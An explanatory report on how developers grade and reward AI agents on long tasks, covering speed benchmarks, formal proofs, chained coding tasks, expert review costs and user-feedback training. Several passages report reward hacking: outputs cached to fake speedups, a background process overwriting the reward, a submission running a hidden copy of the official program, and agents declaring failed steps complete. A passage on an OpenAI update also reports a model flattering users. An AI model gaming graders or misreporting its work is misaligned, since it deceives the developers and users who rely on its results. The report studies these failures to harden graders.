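In other tasks, the agent has to improve a number, such as a program's speed or a model's *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Attempts are easy to rank by that number, a condition that Jason Wei admits most benchmarks don't meet.

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, include 18 tasks that reward speed. One uses simdutf, a library that checks text and converts it between encodings, from which the designers removed the carefully optimised code. The instructions ask the agent to speed up the functions for UTF-8, the most common encoding, without changing any output. The grader first compares the outputs with those of a reference version on hidden inputs. It then times each function on other hidden inputs. The reward is

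$$r = c \cdot v$$

where $c$ is 1 if the outputs are correct, and $v$ is 1 if the speedup is greater than that of the designers' own solution. Otherwise they are 0.

Suppose a step covers three functions, and the agent makes them 2, 4 and 8 times as fast. The grader takes the geometric mean of these speedups, $\sqrt[3]{2 \times 4 \times 8} = 4$. If the designers' solution has a speedup of 3.5, the agent scores 1. It would have scored 0 if its mean had been 3.4 or if it had got a single byte wrong.

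This reward discards much of what the grader measured. In 88% of the failed optimisation steps, the code was correct but not fast enough. An attempt with a speedup of 3.4 earned no more than one with a speedup of 1.1. A developer training on these tasks could reward the speedup itself, so that more groups of attempts would contain differences in reward to learn from.

An agent may also find ways to raise its score without improving the program. When Zeng and colleagues tested their own graders, they wrote a version of an encryption function that stored its outputs and returned them when an input repeated. It appeared to be 194 times as fast as the starting code, compared with 38 times for their genuine solution. The grader now changes the inputs before every timed call. A task that rewarded low loss would need similar protection, because an agent could train its model on the text the grader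 uses to measure loss.

### Proving a formal statement

Mathematics has the most reliable graders for long work. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person writes a statement in a formal language, the agent writes a proof in the same language, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

Suppose the agent must prove that the sum of two even integers $a$ and $b$ is even. The agent writes $a = 2m$ and $b = 2n$, and derives $a + b = 2(m + n)$. The checker accepts the proof, so the reward is 1. If the proof had a gap, or if the agent had changed the statement or assumed an extra axiom, the reward would be 0. The checker applies the same rules to a proof of a million lines, so grading stays reliable however long the proof is.

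*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) and a November 2026 Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems describe a much harder case. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions when it includes no other particles. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. That result is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

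A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people have to judge whether those definitions describe the theory physicists have in mind and how much of the original problem the theorem settles. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on, a fault that proof checkers don't test for.

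Formal proof works best as a reward when a person chooses the statement in advance. An agent that chose the statement itself could earn the reward by proving something easier than the person wanted. Few long deliverables can be stated as theorems. No proof could establish, for example, that a country should replace its coal plants with wind power. A developer might have an agent prove that a hospital billing system never charges twice for the same night, but would first have to define "night" for a patient who arrives at 3 a.m.

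### Chained tasks

Software usually keeps changing after its first version. In a *chained task*, an agent works on one codebase in a series of steps, each starting from the code it wrote earlier. Multi-step SWE consists of 69 such tasks, including the optimisation tasks, with 5 to 15 steps each. The agent has two to four hours per step and a median of 16 hours per task.

One task is to write an interpreter, a program that runs code, for the language Lua. The agent first implements Lua 5.1 and then upgrades its interpreter one version at a time to Lua 5.5. In the fourth step, it receives the Lua 5.4 manual and an instruction to support that version instead of the current one. The grader rebuilds the interpreter from the agent's source code and runs the official Lua 5.4 tests. It also runs other programs and compares the output with that of the real Lua. The interpreter should reject some of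 these programs, a kind of test that was missing when Carlini's agents wrote their compiler. The agent earns 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. Either way, it starts the next step from its own code.

Zeng and colleagues had nine models attempt each task four times:

| Model | Attempts that passed every step | Tasks solved in at least one of four attempts | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
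| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5% | 15.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.0% | 8.7% | 24.4% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 2.9% | 5.8% | 22.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13.9% |

Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. Across all models, attempts passed every step 15.0% of the time on optimisation tasks, but only 2.9% of the time on tasks like the Lua one, where the agent upgrades its own program through successive versions.

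Rewarding each step separately helps most when complete success is rare. Grok 4.7 passes every step in 1.4% of its attempts, so about 89% of groups of eight attempts would contain no complete success. Averaging the rewards over the steps, as the settings for the Lua task do, would produce different rewards for training to compare in many more groups.

Failures tend to occur together. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of steps and 18.5% of whole tasks. A typical task has eight steps, so if each step's result were independent, it would pass all eight only about 1% of the time. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Early mistakes may well spoil later work, but the same pattern would appear if some tasks were harder than others. Zeng and colleagues suggest separating the two explanations by starting agents from a correct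 solution at each step.

Chained tasks also partly test maintainability, which ordinary tests leave out. An agent that writes tangled code has to change it a few hours later, and may lose rewards if it can't. The test is easier than in a real project, though, because the steps follow the public history of existing software. An agent that knows what changed in Lua 5.4 can prepare for it while writing the first version.

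### Rewards for intermediate steps

Even in a chained task, one reward covers hours of work. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, give a reward for every action instead. They trained a small Qwen model on Sudoku, Minesweeper and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to marked places. For each, an ordinary program can work out the best next moves. Any of these moves earns +1, any other legal move earns 0, and an illegal move earns −1.

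In Minesweeper, the player must uncover cells without hitting hidden mines, using numbers that show how many neighbouring cells contain one. The program works out every arrangement of mines that fits the visible numbers. Suppose four arrangements fit, and cell A has a mine in none of them but cell B has a mine in one. Uncovering A earns +1. Uncovering B earns 0 even if B is safe, because the agent took a needless risk. A reward given only at the end could have reinforced the lucky guess.

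At each position, the model proposes four moves, and the training program compares their rewards. If the rewards are +1, 0, 0 and −1, their mean is 0, so training makes the first move more likely and the last less likely. The game then continues with one of the highest-scoring moves. A good move gets credit even if the agent later loses, unlike in training where every action in an attempt shares the same final reward.

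| Puzzle | Solved before training | Solved after training with a reward at the end | Solved after training with a reward for each move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2% | 12.2% | 28.4% |
| Sudoku | 0.0% | 29.0% | 80.6% |
| Minesweeper | 0.2% | 4.2% | 32.6% |

The extra rewards may not account for the whole difference. The two methods used different amounts of computing, and choosing the highest-scoring move each time led the model to better positions during training.

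The method also needs a reliable checker. On Sokoban, the researchers swapped the +1 and 0 rewards on a random 20% of legal moves, and the success rate after training fell from 28.4% to 14.6%. With 40% swapped it was 16.8%, so the results are noisy, but in both cases at least half of the improvement disappeared. The experiment tested only random errors. Errors that an agent could learn to exploit would probably do more harm.

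No program can calculate the best next action in designing a billing system. In simulated customer service, Yuan and colleagues instead had a stronger model suggest actions and rewarded a smaller model for matching them. On airline tasks it had not trained on, the smaller model succeeded 26.1% of the time before training, 34.8% after training with a reward at the end, and 46.4% after training with the stronger model's guidance. Yuan and colleagues consider the method's main limitation to be its dependence on a reliable source of correct actions, and a company training the world's best model has no stronger model to supply them. The tests between steps of a chained task give much less frequent rewards, but they don't require anyone to know the best next action.

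### Producing environments and what they cost

Agents can now build many of the shorter environments themselves. In *MindForge*, Chen, Chawa and colleagues (2026) describe agents that prepare the broken project and write the grading script for a bug fix. The researchers tried this on about 3,900 pull requests in four programming languages. SWE-Universe, a similar system from the Qwen Team, produced about 800,000 environments from pull requests. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model on a large set of checkable tasks that the team generated.

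These figures are mostly for single code changes. Long tasks still take a lot of skilled human work. Each PaperBench rubric took an expert several full days, spread over multiple weeks, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write rubrics well enough. In Multi-step SWE, engineers with at least five years' experience reviewed every task twice, and every step needed a working solution. One task is to write a PHP interpreter, and the solution to its first step is about 37,000 lines long.

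Graders for long tasks also need protection from cheating. Zeng and colleagues found other attacks besides the encryption function that stored its outputs. In one, a program running in the background could overwrite the reward with a 1. In another, the submission contained a compressed copy of the official program it was supposed to replace, and passed by running that copy. They added a check after each successful attack.

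Running a long task can cost more than building it. In 2025, a 12-hour attempt at a PaperBench task by o1 cost about $400, and judging it cost another $66. At those prices, a group of eight attempts would have cost about $3,700, and ten groups about $37,000. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that a very complex software task can cost $20,000 to build. The price of running models changes quickly, but the comparison supports Mechanize's argument that saving money on a task's design can waste far more on computing.

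A task that takes people a long time is not necessarily good for training. *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work* (Garg, 2026) gives the example of changing the colours throughout a large Excel workbook, which could take a person days but an agent can do with a short script. Garg runs Theta Software, which builds environments, including finance tasks that take people 15 hours on average. Garg argues that a long task is most useful when early decisions affect what the agent should do later, such as when an agent misreads a log and takes an investigation in the wrong direction.

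### What these tasks decide in advance

These tasks have a checkable end because someone has already made many of the decisions that a real project requires. *Repo0* (2026) notes that NL2Repo-Bench gives agents the original program's architecture and detailed descriptions of its modules. *NL2Repo-Bench* says the agents design the architecture themselves, but its documents include the expected folders and the functions that the tests use. This detail keeps the tests from failing good work, but it also leaves the agent fewer design decisions to make.

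The difference is greater in research. An agent that reproduces a paper knows which question to ask, which experiments to run and roughly what results to expect. If its results differ, it has probably made a mistake. In new research on why a battery material degrades, a surprising result might be a mistake or a discovery, and finding out which may take months. The researchers also have to decide whether the question is still worth pursuing.

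The tasks do give agents some practice in deciding when to stop, because an agent that can't see the hidden tests has to judge whether its work is finished. Agents in Multi-step SWE often judged badly. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete without mentioning any problem, and only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. One agent, asked to write a program that lays out web pages, passed all the public tests, including two on "floating" elements, which text flows around. The hidden tests included 22 on floating elements and showed that the program got the elements' sizes wrong.

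The agents that passed such steps had more often compared their work with an independent source, such as the original program, instead of relying only on their own tests. Training on hidden tests would reward this habit, which is useful in almost any project. But in real work, deciding when to stop also means judging whether a further improvement is worth the effort. The designer of these tasks has already made that judgment by choosing the tests or the required speed.

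Programmers seldom need exact copies, but Barnett and colleagues note that engineers do copy existing behaviour when they replace an old system or move software to a new platform. They think the tasks train abilities that any long project needs, such as following detailed instructions, recovering from earlier mistakes and not settling for work that only looks good enough. They see replication training as a possible bridge to some later method. Mechanize has also said that its environments will cover coordinating with other people and changing priorities after an interruption.

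This is a good reply to the charge that the tasks are too artificial to be useful, because much of the time in a large project goes into carrying out decisions. An agent that did this reliably would be valuable even if people made all the decisions. But the reply leaves open how to grade the decisions themselves. Garg would leave some information out of the instructions, so that the agent has to explore and interpret what it finds. Garg accepts that this increases the number of valid answers a grader has to recognise, and recommends a judging agent that can inspect both the result and how the agent reached it. So leaving more decisions to the agent tends to bring back the problems with using models as judges.

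Chained tasks partly avoid this problem. The graders in Multi-step SWE mostly test a program from the outside, so the agent can choose its internal design, and later steps can expose a bad choice. A developer could try something similar for research questions by giving an agent only the papers published before a certain year and rewarding it for choosing questions that later proved fruitful. But the model's training data might include later papers, and the grader could not identify a good question that nobody had pursued.

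## What expert and user review costs and what it yields

When a program cannot grade a long deliverable and a model judge is too easy to exploit, a developer can rely on people. The Qwen Team considers expert judgment faithful and hard to fool, but too expensive for the scale that training demands. The cost depends on how the experts spend their time. An hour spent writing a rubric can contribute to thousands of rewards, rather than the single reward that comes from an hour spent reading one attempt.

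### How much work an expert can grade

Experts can score each attempt or rank several attempts at the same task. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, measured how long this takes. The tasks call for documents, spreadsheets, slides, design files and other work products. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and an expert needed 109 minutes to review a model's version for the first time, so an hour of review covered about 3.7 hours of work.

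But training needs several attempts at each task. At 109 minutes per review, an expert would need 14.5 hours to review eight attempts, more than twice as long as doing the task. The expert would probably get faster after the first few, but writing a reference solution might still be a better use of the time.

Review also uses up most of the time that an agent saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a task takes if a person tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the work if it is not good enough:

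$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

Here $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the review time, $H$ the time a person needs for the task, and $w$ the share of the model's results that beat a professional's. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and beat the professional's result 39% of the time, so $T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360$ minutes. The model alone was 90 times as fast as a person, but with review and human rework the process was only 1.12 times as fast. Even if every result had been good enough, the process would have been only 3.6 times as fast.

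*Remote Labor Index* (2025) describes a quicker kind of review for freelance projects, in which evaluators judge the work as a reasonable client would. They took 11.4 minutes on average to accept or reject a piece of work and 17.4 minutes to compare two, with limits of 20 and 30 minutes. Three evaluators judge each case and the majority decides, so a verdict takes about 34 minutes of evaluator time for a single piece of work and 52 minutes for a comparison.

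Reviewing research can take much longer. Grading the PaperBench replications described earlier by hand took tens of hours per paper, which may be no less than the 48 hours the human participants spent on the work.

Experts can instead write an answer key, a rubric or a guide to how the work should go, which a model judge then applies to every attempt. In *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), expert-written guides help agents turn designs into web pages and produce course material, and the same guides help judges evaluate the results. Experts can also correct a model judge's verdicts, and a developer can train the judge on those corrections. The specialised proof grader that outperformed GPT-5.5 was built mainly from about 2,000 expert annotations.

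The table compares these arrangements. It assumes that a rubric takes 24 hours to write, in line with the several full days that each PaperBench rubric took.

| What the expert does | Expert time | Graded per expert hour |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects a freelance project | 34 minutes, for three people | 1.8 projects |
| Compares two versions of a freelance project | 52 minutes, for three people | 1.1 comparisons |
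| Reviews a professional deliverable | 109 minutes | 0.55 deliverables |
| Writes a rubric for 8 attempts | 24 hours | 0.33 attempts |
| Writes a rubric for 800 attempts | 24 hours | 33 attempts |

Writing a rubric is a very good use of an expert's time if the developer returns to the task many times, but not if the rubric will grade only a single group of eight attempts. Correcting a model judge could make even better use of that time, because the corrections may improve the judge's grading of tasks the expert never saw. In both cases, a model still gives the final grade, with the weaknesses described earlier.

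### How far experts agree

In GDPval, two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and an automated grader agreed with the experts on 66%. If we ignore ties and assume that experts make mistakes independently, 71% agreement means that each expert picks the better deliverable about 82% of the time. A majority vote of three experts would be right about 92% of the time, at three times the cost.

Other experts later reviewed a sample of tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional, and they preferred the model's version in 23% of their ratings. An agent trained on the original verdicts would have learned to avoid some work that these experts preferred.

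Experts may also share preferences that an agent can learn to satisfy. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall in the original tests, winning or tying 47.6% of the time, and was particularly good at formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 detailed instructions, mostly about checking its formatting, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Presentation matters in professional work, but it is easier to improve than the analysis, so training might improve it first. Reviewers were not told who had produced each file, but the style sometimes made it clear, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

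Evaluators agreed much more often on whether to accept or reject the freelance projects, at 94.4%, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark appeared in October 2025. If each evaluator accepted 5% of the work, kappa (agreement corrected for chance) would be about 0.41.

When evaluators compared two versions and could also call them equal, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They chose opposite winners 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were about whether either version was better. For training, that is less harmful than disagreement about which attempt is better. *Remote Labor Index* predicts that evaluators will agree less often on whether to accept work as agents produce more complex work. It suggests more experienced evaluators and longer reviews as a remedy, though both would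 raise the cost.

### Putting the experts' judgment into a program

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses experts only before grading begins. More than 250 specialists contributed to the benchmark, which covers professional work in 55 fields. Many of the tasks are past projects that took an expert days or weeks. For each task, the expert supplies the input files, the correct result and a way to score attempts. Engineers turn these into a program and test it. A committee of experts checks that the supplied result is correct and that the scoring is neither too strict nor too lenient.

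Most of the tasks use a *gate* before a score. The program first checks a condition that any acceptable result must meet, and an attempt that fails gets zero however good the rest of it is. If $g$ is 1 when the attempt passes the gate and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is a quality score between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$r = g \times q$$

In a task to machine a metal part, for example, the gate might be that the cutting tool never collides with anything, and the quality score might measure how closely the surface matches the design. An attempt with a surface score of 0.95 would get 0 if it caused a collision, while an attempt that scored 0.80 without a collision would keep its 0.80.

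A gate would also help with the report on replacing coal plants. Under the rubric described earlier, a report that got the costs wrong still scored 0.63. If correct costs were a gate, it would score zero. But more groups of attempts would then score all zeros, so a developer should reserve gates for faults that make the work useless.

The grading program gives the same attempt the same score every time, but that does not settle disagreements between experts. If two tax lawyers would have prepared a return differently, the program gives the higher score to whichever version the committee approved. The designers reduce this problem by rejecting tasks with no checkable result. They would turn down a request to design a role-playing game with monsters but accept a request to reproduce a particular game, because a program can play the copy and the original and compare them. Like other reproduction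 tasks, copying a game leaves out many of the decisions that made the work hard to grade.

Current scores show how much the grading standard matters. *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) lists a GDPval score of 84.9%, reported by OpenAI, for GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026. In June, Sun and colleagues found that the same model, running in OpenAI's Codex software, fully passed only 24.0% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam and none in the hardest tier. The tasks differ, so the grading cannot explain the whole gap. But GDPval compares an agent's work with that of one professional, which may also contain mistakes, while a full pass on Agents' Last Exam requires meeting every condition.

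Agents have since improved. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the best model in late November 2026 was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which passed 45.9% of the 122 tasks in a revised public set and averaged 77.4% with partial credit. GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6% and averaged 73.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 59.3% without specifying whether that is a pass rate or an average score, and does not list a GDPval score.

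### The expert-data industry

Several companies recruit experts and sell their work to AI developers. The best-documented is Mercor, a startup founded in 2023. According to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

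Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Mercor's gross revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Mercor says it can draw on more than five million experts.

About two thirds of the gross revenue goes to those experts, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the reporting. They include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates. Pay varies by field. In December 2026, an AITraining.jobs listing, *Geophysics Expert*, offered $80 to $90 an hour for work for Mercor, reviewing mineral exploration data and designing tests for AI models.

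These figures give a rough idea of how much grading the industry could do. Two thirds of $614 million is about $409 million, which would buy 4.8 million hours at $85 each. If experts had spent all those hours reviewing deliverables at GDPval's pace, they would have graded about 2.6 million in six months. DeepSeek's automatic graders scored twice as many answers in its first reasoning run. Many contractors earn less than $85 an hour, so the true number of hours is probably higher, but contractors also spend much of their time writing tasks and rubrics.

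Mercor's rivals include Scale AI, Surge AI, Turing and Handshake AI. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI's revenue had exceeded $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for Scale AI. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue was $35 million at the end of 2024. Surge AI also publishes benchmarks of professional work, including *DAYJOB*, in which agents do 50 tax assignments that involve 1,789 files. An agent passes an assignment if it meets 95% of a rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time.

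A supplier that works for several developers learns what each of them is training its models to do, so clients worry about security and independence. After Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with it. Mercor suffered an attack through its software suppliers in March 2026. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子's account of Wired's reporting. Mercor hopes to win Chinese AI developers as clients and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

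Review quality is harder for an outsider to judge. OpenAI required GDPval's experts to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and an average of five people reviewed each task. Such checks also take expert time, and they may not catch contractors who secretly use a language model. A developer who bought those contractors' reviews would be paying expert rates for a model's judgments.

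The industry's leaders expect demand for specialised knowledge to grow as models become more capable. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, argues this in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. He has an obvious interest in the claim, but revenue so far is consistent with it. Mercor also hedged in July by buying Deeptune, which builds simulated business software where agents can practise. Some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback on some kinds of work.

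### The price of one pass

Suppose a developer has 100 long tasks. The agent makes eight attempts at each, and an expert spends six hours reviewing each attempt, at $120 an hour. The total is

$$100 \times 8 \times 6 \times \$120 = \$576{,}000$$

This pays for one pass through the tasks, which gives the model 100 groups of attempts to learn from.

The assumed rate is realistic. If an expert earns $85 an hour and the supplier passes on two thirds of what it charges, the developer pays $127.50, which raises the total to $612,000. (Patwardhan and colleagues valued a 109-minute review at only $86, or $47 an hour, but they used median wages and say that these probably understate what such experienced people cost.)

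Review time matters more. GDPval's experts needed 27% as long to review the work as a professional needed to do it. If that ratio held for longer tasks, the cost of a pass would be as follows:

| Time a person needs for the task | Review of each attempt | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 hours | 1.8 hours | $185,000 |
| 22 hours | 6 hours | $612,000 |
| 40 hours | 10.8 hours | $1.1 million |
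| 160 hours | 43 hours | $4.4 million |

The original example therefore describes tasks of about three working days. A leading developer could afford many passes through 100 month-long tasks. A single pass through 10,000 such tasks would cost $440 million and take 3.5 million hours, about 70% of the contractor time estimated above for Mercor in the first half of the year. At that scale, finding enough good reviewers could be as hard as paying them.

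The developer could instead pay experts to write the rubrics once and have a model grade the attempts. At 24 hours each, 100 rubrics cost $306,000. If grading costs $66 per attempt, as it did with PaperBench's cheaper judge in 2025, each pass of 800 attempts adds $52,800. To check that the judge is still reliable, the developer could also pay experts to spend six hours on each of a random 5% of the attempts, which adds $30,600 per pass.

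| Arrangement | One pass | Ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts review every attempt for six hours | $612,000 | $6.1 million |
| Experts write rubrics and a model judge grades | $359,000 | $834,000 |
| The same, with experts checking 5% of attempts | $389,000 | $1.1 million |

A 5% sample is 40 attempts per pass. If the agent uses a new trick in 2% of its attempts, the sample has a 45% chance of including none of them. Once the trick spreads to 10% of attempts, that chance falls to 1.5%. Random checks are therefore likely to reveal a trick only after training has begun to reinforce it, though the developer can still go back to an earlier version of the model. Checking the highest-scoring attempts first would probably reveal it sooner.

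These savings depend on the rubric covering what the expert would have noticed. In the Scale AI experiment, a strong judge applied the rubrics fairly well, yet the trained model's answers contained more false claims. Experts checking a sample for overall quality could have noticed this, but only if they read the answers rather than just going through the rubric again. The third arrangement is therefore worth much more than the second, and it costs only about a third more over ten passes.

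### Users as graders

Users review an agent's work without payment because they need the result. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team turned such reviews into training data. The team collected 125,528 sessions in which senior software engineers at its own company worked with a coding assistant. In each session, a model judge used the engineer's next message to label the agent's previous response.

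A message such as "no, revert it" is clearly negative, and a rephrased request suggests that the agent misunderstood it. The judge must quote the words that support its label and choose "neutral" when in doubt. Excluding each session's opening request, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. If an expert had spent five minutes on each of the 535,737 labels in the full set, the labeling would have cost about $5.7 million.

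The team trained on these labels with a method called Span-KTO. It treats the agent's whole response to one request as a unit, or *span*, and measures how much more probable the response has become since training began:

$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is the probability of token $y_t$ under the model in training, given everything before it, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)$ is its probability under the original model. If $r(S)$ is 0.69, the response has become twice as likely. Training raises $r(S)$ for responses that users liked and lowers it for those they rejected, relative to a running average. The model simply learns to imitate the neutral responses.

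For comparison, the team trained another model to imitate all the responses, good and bad. Span-KTO did better on all five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Imitation | Span-KTO | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aone-bench (private) | 14.8% | 28.1% | +13.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | – | – | +7.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% | +5.6 |
| OctoBench | 62.3% | 67.4% | +5.1 |

(The fifth was SWE-bench Pro.) Both models trained on the same sessions, so the gains come from how the team used the feedback, not from extra practice on the company's software. Tests measured the gain on SWE-bench, so that gain cannot come from pleasing users. However, the largest gain was on the company's own benchmark, and the team compared the best saved version of each model, which can exaggerate differences.

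Leaving rejected responses out of imitation training lowered the average score on the three SWE-bench versions from 41.8% to 37.2%. Giving them 80% of the normal weight instead raised the score to 44.4%, but giving them half the normal weight lowered it to 35.1%. A rejected response may contain hours of sensible work and one mistake, so a model that never sees it can't learn from the good parts.

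User feedback has its own biases. People complain far more readily than they praise, and silence can mean they are satisfied, have not looked, or have given up. Some complaints are unfair, such as when the agent followed an instruction the user later regretted. The Qwen Team's judge records whether a complaint was reasonable, but the training formula uses only whether the feedback was positive or negative.

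Users can also react only to what they notice. Senior engineers may read the code an assistant writes, but hospital clerks using a billing system would not see a security hole. And an agent can win approval by being agreeable. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and later said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem.

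The Qwen Team avoided one version of this problem by not training a reward model on the feedback, since an agent could learn to exploit such a model. The recorded sessions were also fixed, so the agent could not influence the verdicts during training. But the team hopes to repeat the process with sessions from each improved model. If one version learns to make weak work sound finished, users may approve more of it, and the next round of training would reinforce that behavior.

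### Verdicts that arrive months later

A user's next message usually comes within minutes, and an expert's review within days. Some faults take much longer to appear. A billing system may work well until the hospital changes insurers, and only the engineer who has to modify it will discover how tangled the code is. If the coal report underestimates the cost of storing power, nobody may know until the country has built the storage. The Qwen Team's method would miss such faults, or attribute them to the wrong response, because it uses each message to judge the response just before it.

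Waiting for the real outcome slows training, and spending more money doesn't shorten the wait. A developer could start thousands of projects at once, but if each outcome took six months, the model could learn from only two successive rounds a year, compared with the 10,400 updates in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. By the time the outcomes arrived, the developer would probably have replaced the model that did the work, and the new one might make different mistakes.

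Late outcomes are also hard to interpret because they depend partly on luck. A government might cancel a good energy plan, or falling gas prices might make a bad one succeed. Luck averages out over many attempts at maths problems, but a country will carry out only one energy plan.

Delayed verdicts may be more useful for checking quicker graders than for rewarding agents directly. A developer could have experts and model judges score a set of projects on completion, then compare those scores a year later with each system's maintenance cost or each forecast's accuracy. If the early scores predicted the outcomes, the developer could keep using those graders for training. If fluent reports had scored well but proved wrong, the developer would know to correct the graders' preference for fluency, though by then the model would have trained on it for a year.

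## Whether training on checkable tasks improves work that cannot be checked

If agents learned most of what long work requires from tasks a program can grade, developers would need far fewer expert reviews and could rely less on outcomes that take months to arrive. Dario Amodei thinks this is already happening to a substantial degree, while Dwarkesh Patel doubts that skill at checkable tasks will carry over to running a company. Small experiments have found some carry-over between similar tasks. For example, Yuan and colleagues' customer-service model improved on airline tasks it had not trained on. For leading models, most of the evidence comes from comparing how well they do, and how fast they improve, on work that can be checked and work that cannot.

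### What each view predicts

If skills carry over well, agents should improve at about the same pace on both kinds of work, even if they start further behind on the kind that is hard to check. If skills carry over badly, the gap should widen. Suppose agents have a time horizon of 24 hours on checkable work, doubling every 3.6 months, and one of 3 hours on uncheckable work:

| Months from now | Checkable work | Uncheckable work, same pace | Uncheckable work, half the pace |
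|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 | 242 hours | 30 hours | 10 hours |
| 24 | 2,438 hours | 305 hours | 30 hours |

If uncheckable work improves at the same pace as checkable work, it stays about 11 months behind. If it improves at half the pace, it is nearly 23 months behind after two years, and the gap is still growing. A developer could wait out a fixed delay, but would need better rewards for the uncheckable work itself if the delay kept growing.

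Toby Ord claimed in June 2026 that uncheckable skills follow a lower curve than checkable ones, whereas Anthropic describes progress as uniform. The two claims may be compatible, because a lower curve can still rise at the same pace. They conflict if Ord's lower curve is also flatter, or if Anthropic means that agents are equally good at both kinds of work.

In earlier work, METR found that time horizons were shorter in some fields than in others but grew exponentially at similar rates. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. However, researchers can fit such a trend only where they can score the attempts, so it may not extend to work that cannot be checked.

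### METR's November 2026 update

In November 2026 METR tried to cover both kinds of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026), METR combined 222 tasks from its older set with 36 harder ones in 12 categories, and separately gave models 75 tasks that involved reproducing a program. METR often could not find experts who could beat the best models on coding and optimisation.

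The 27-hour figure is rough. For 31 of the 36 new tasks, specialists estimated the human time because measuring it was too expensive. Some tasks would take a person hundreds of hours or require rare skills. A reanalysis of METR's method, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that systematic errors in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put this one anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but it could still be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

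The models' advantage shrank quickly when a task required them to choose a promising research direction, assess someone else's work, or make a decision that nobody could immediately check. In one test, METR asked models to invent evaluations that would help it study AI progress, and its researchers scored the proposals. The models tended to propose familiar tests with automatically checkable results, even when told to propose something else. Training on checkable tasks may have taught them this habit, but they could also have learned it from the published benchmarks in their training text, most of which are automatically checkable.

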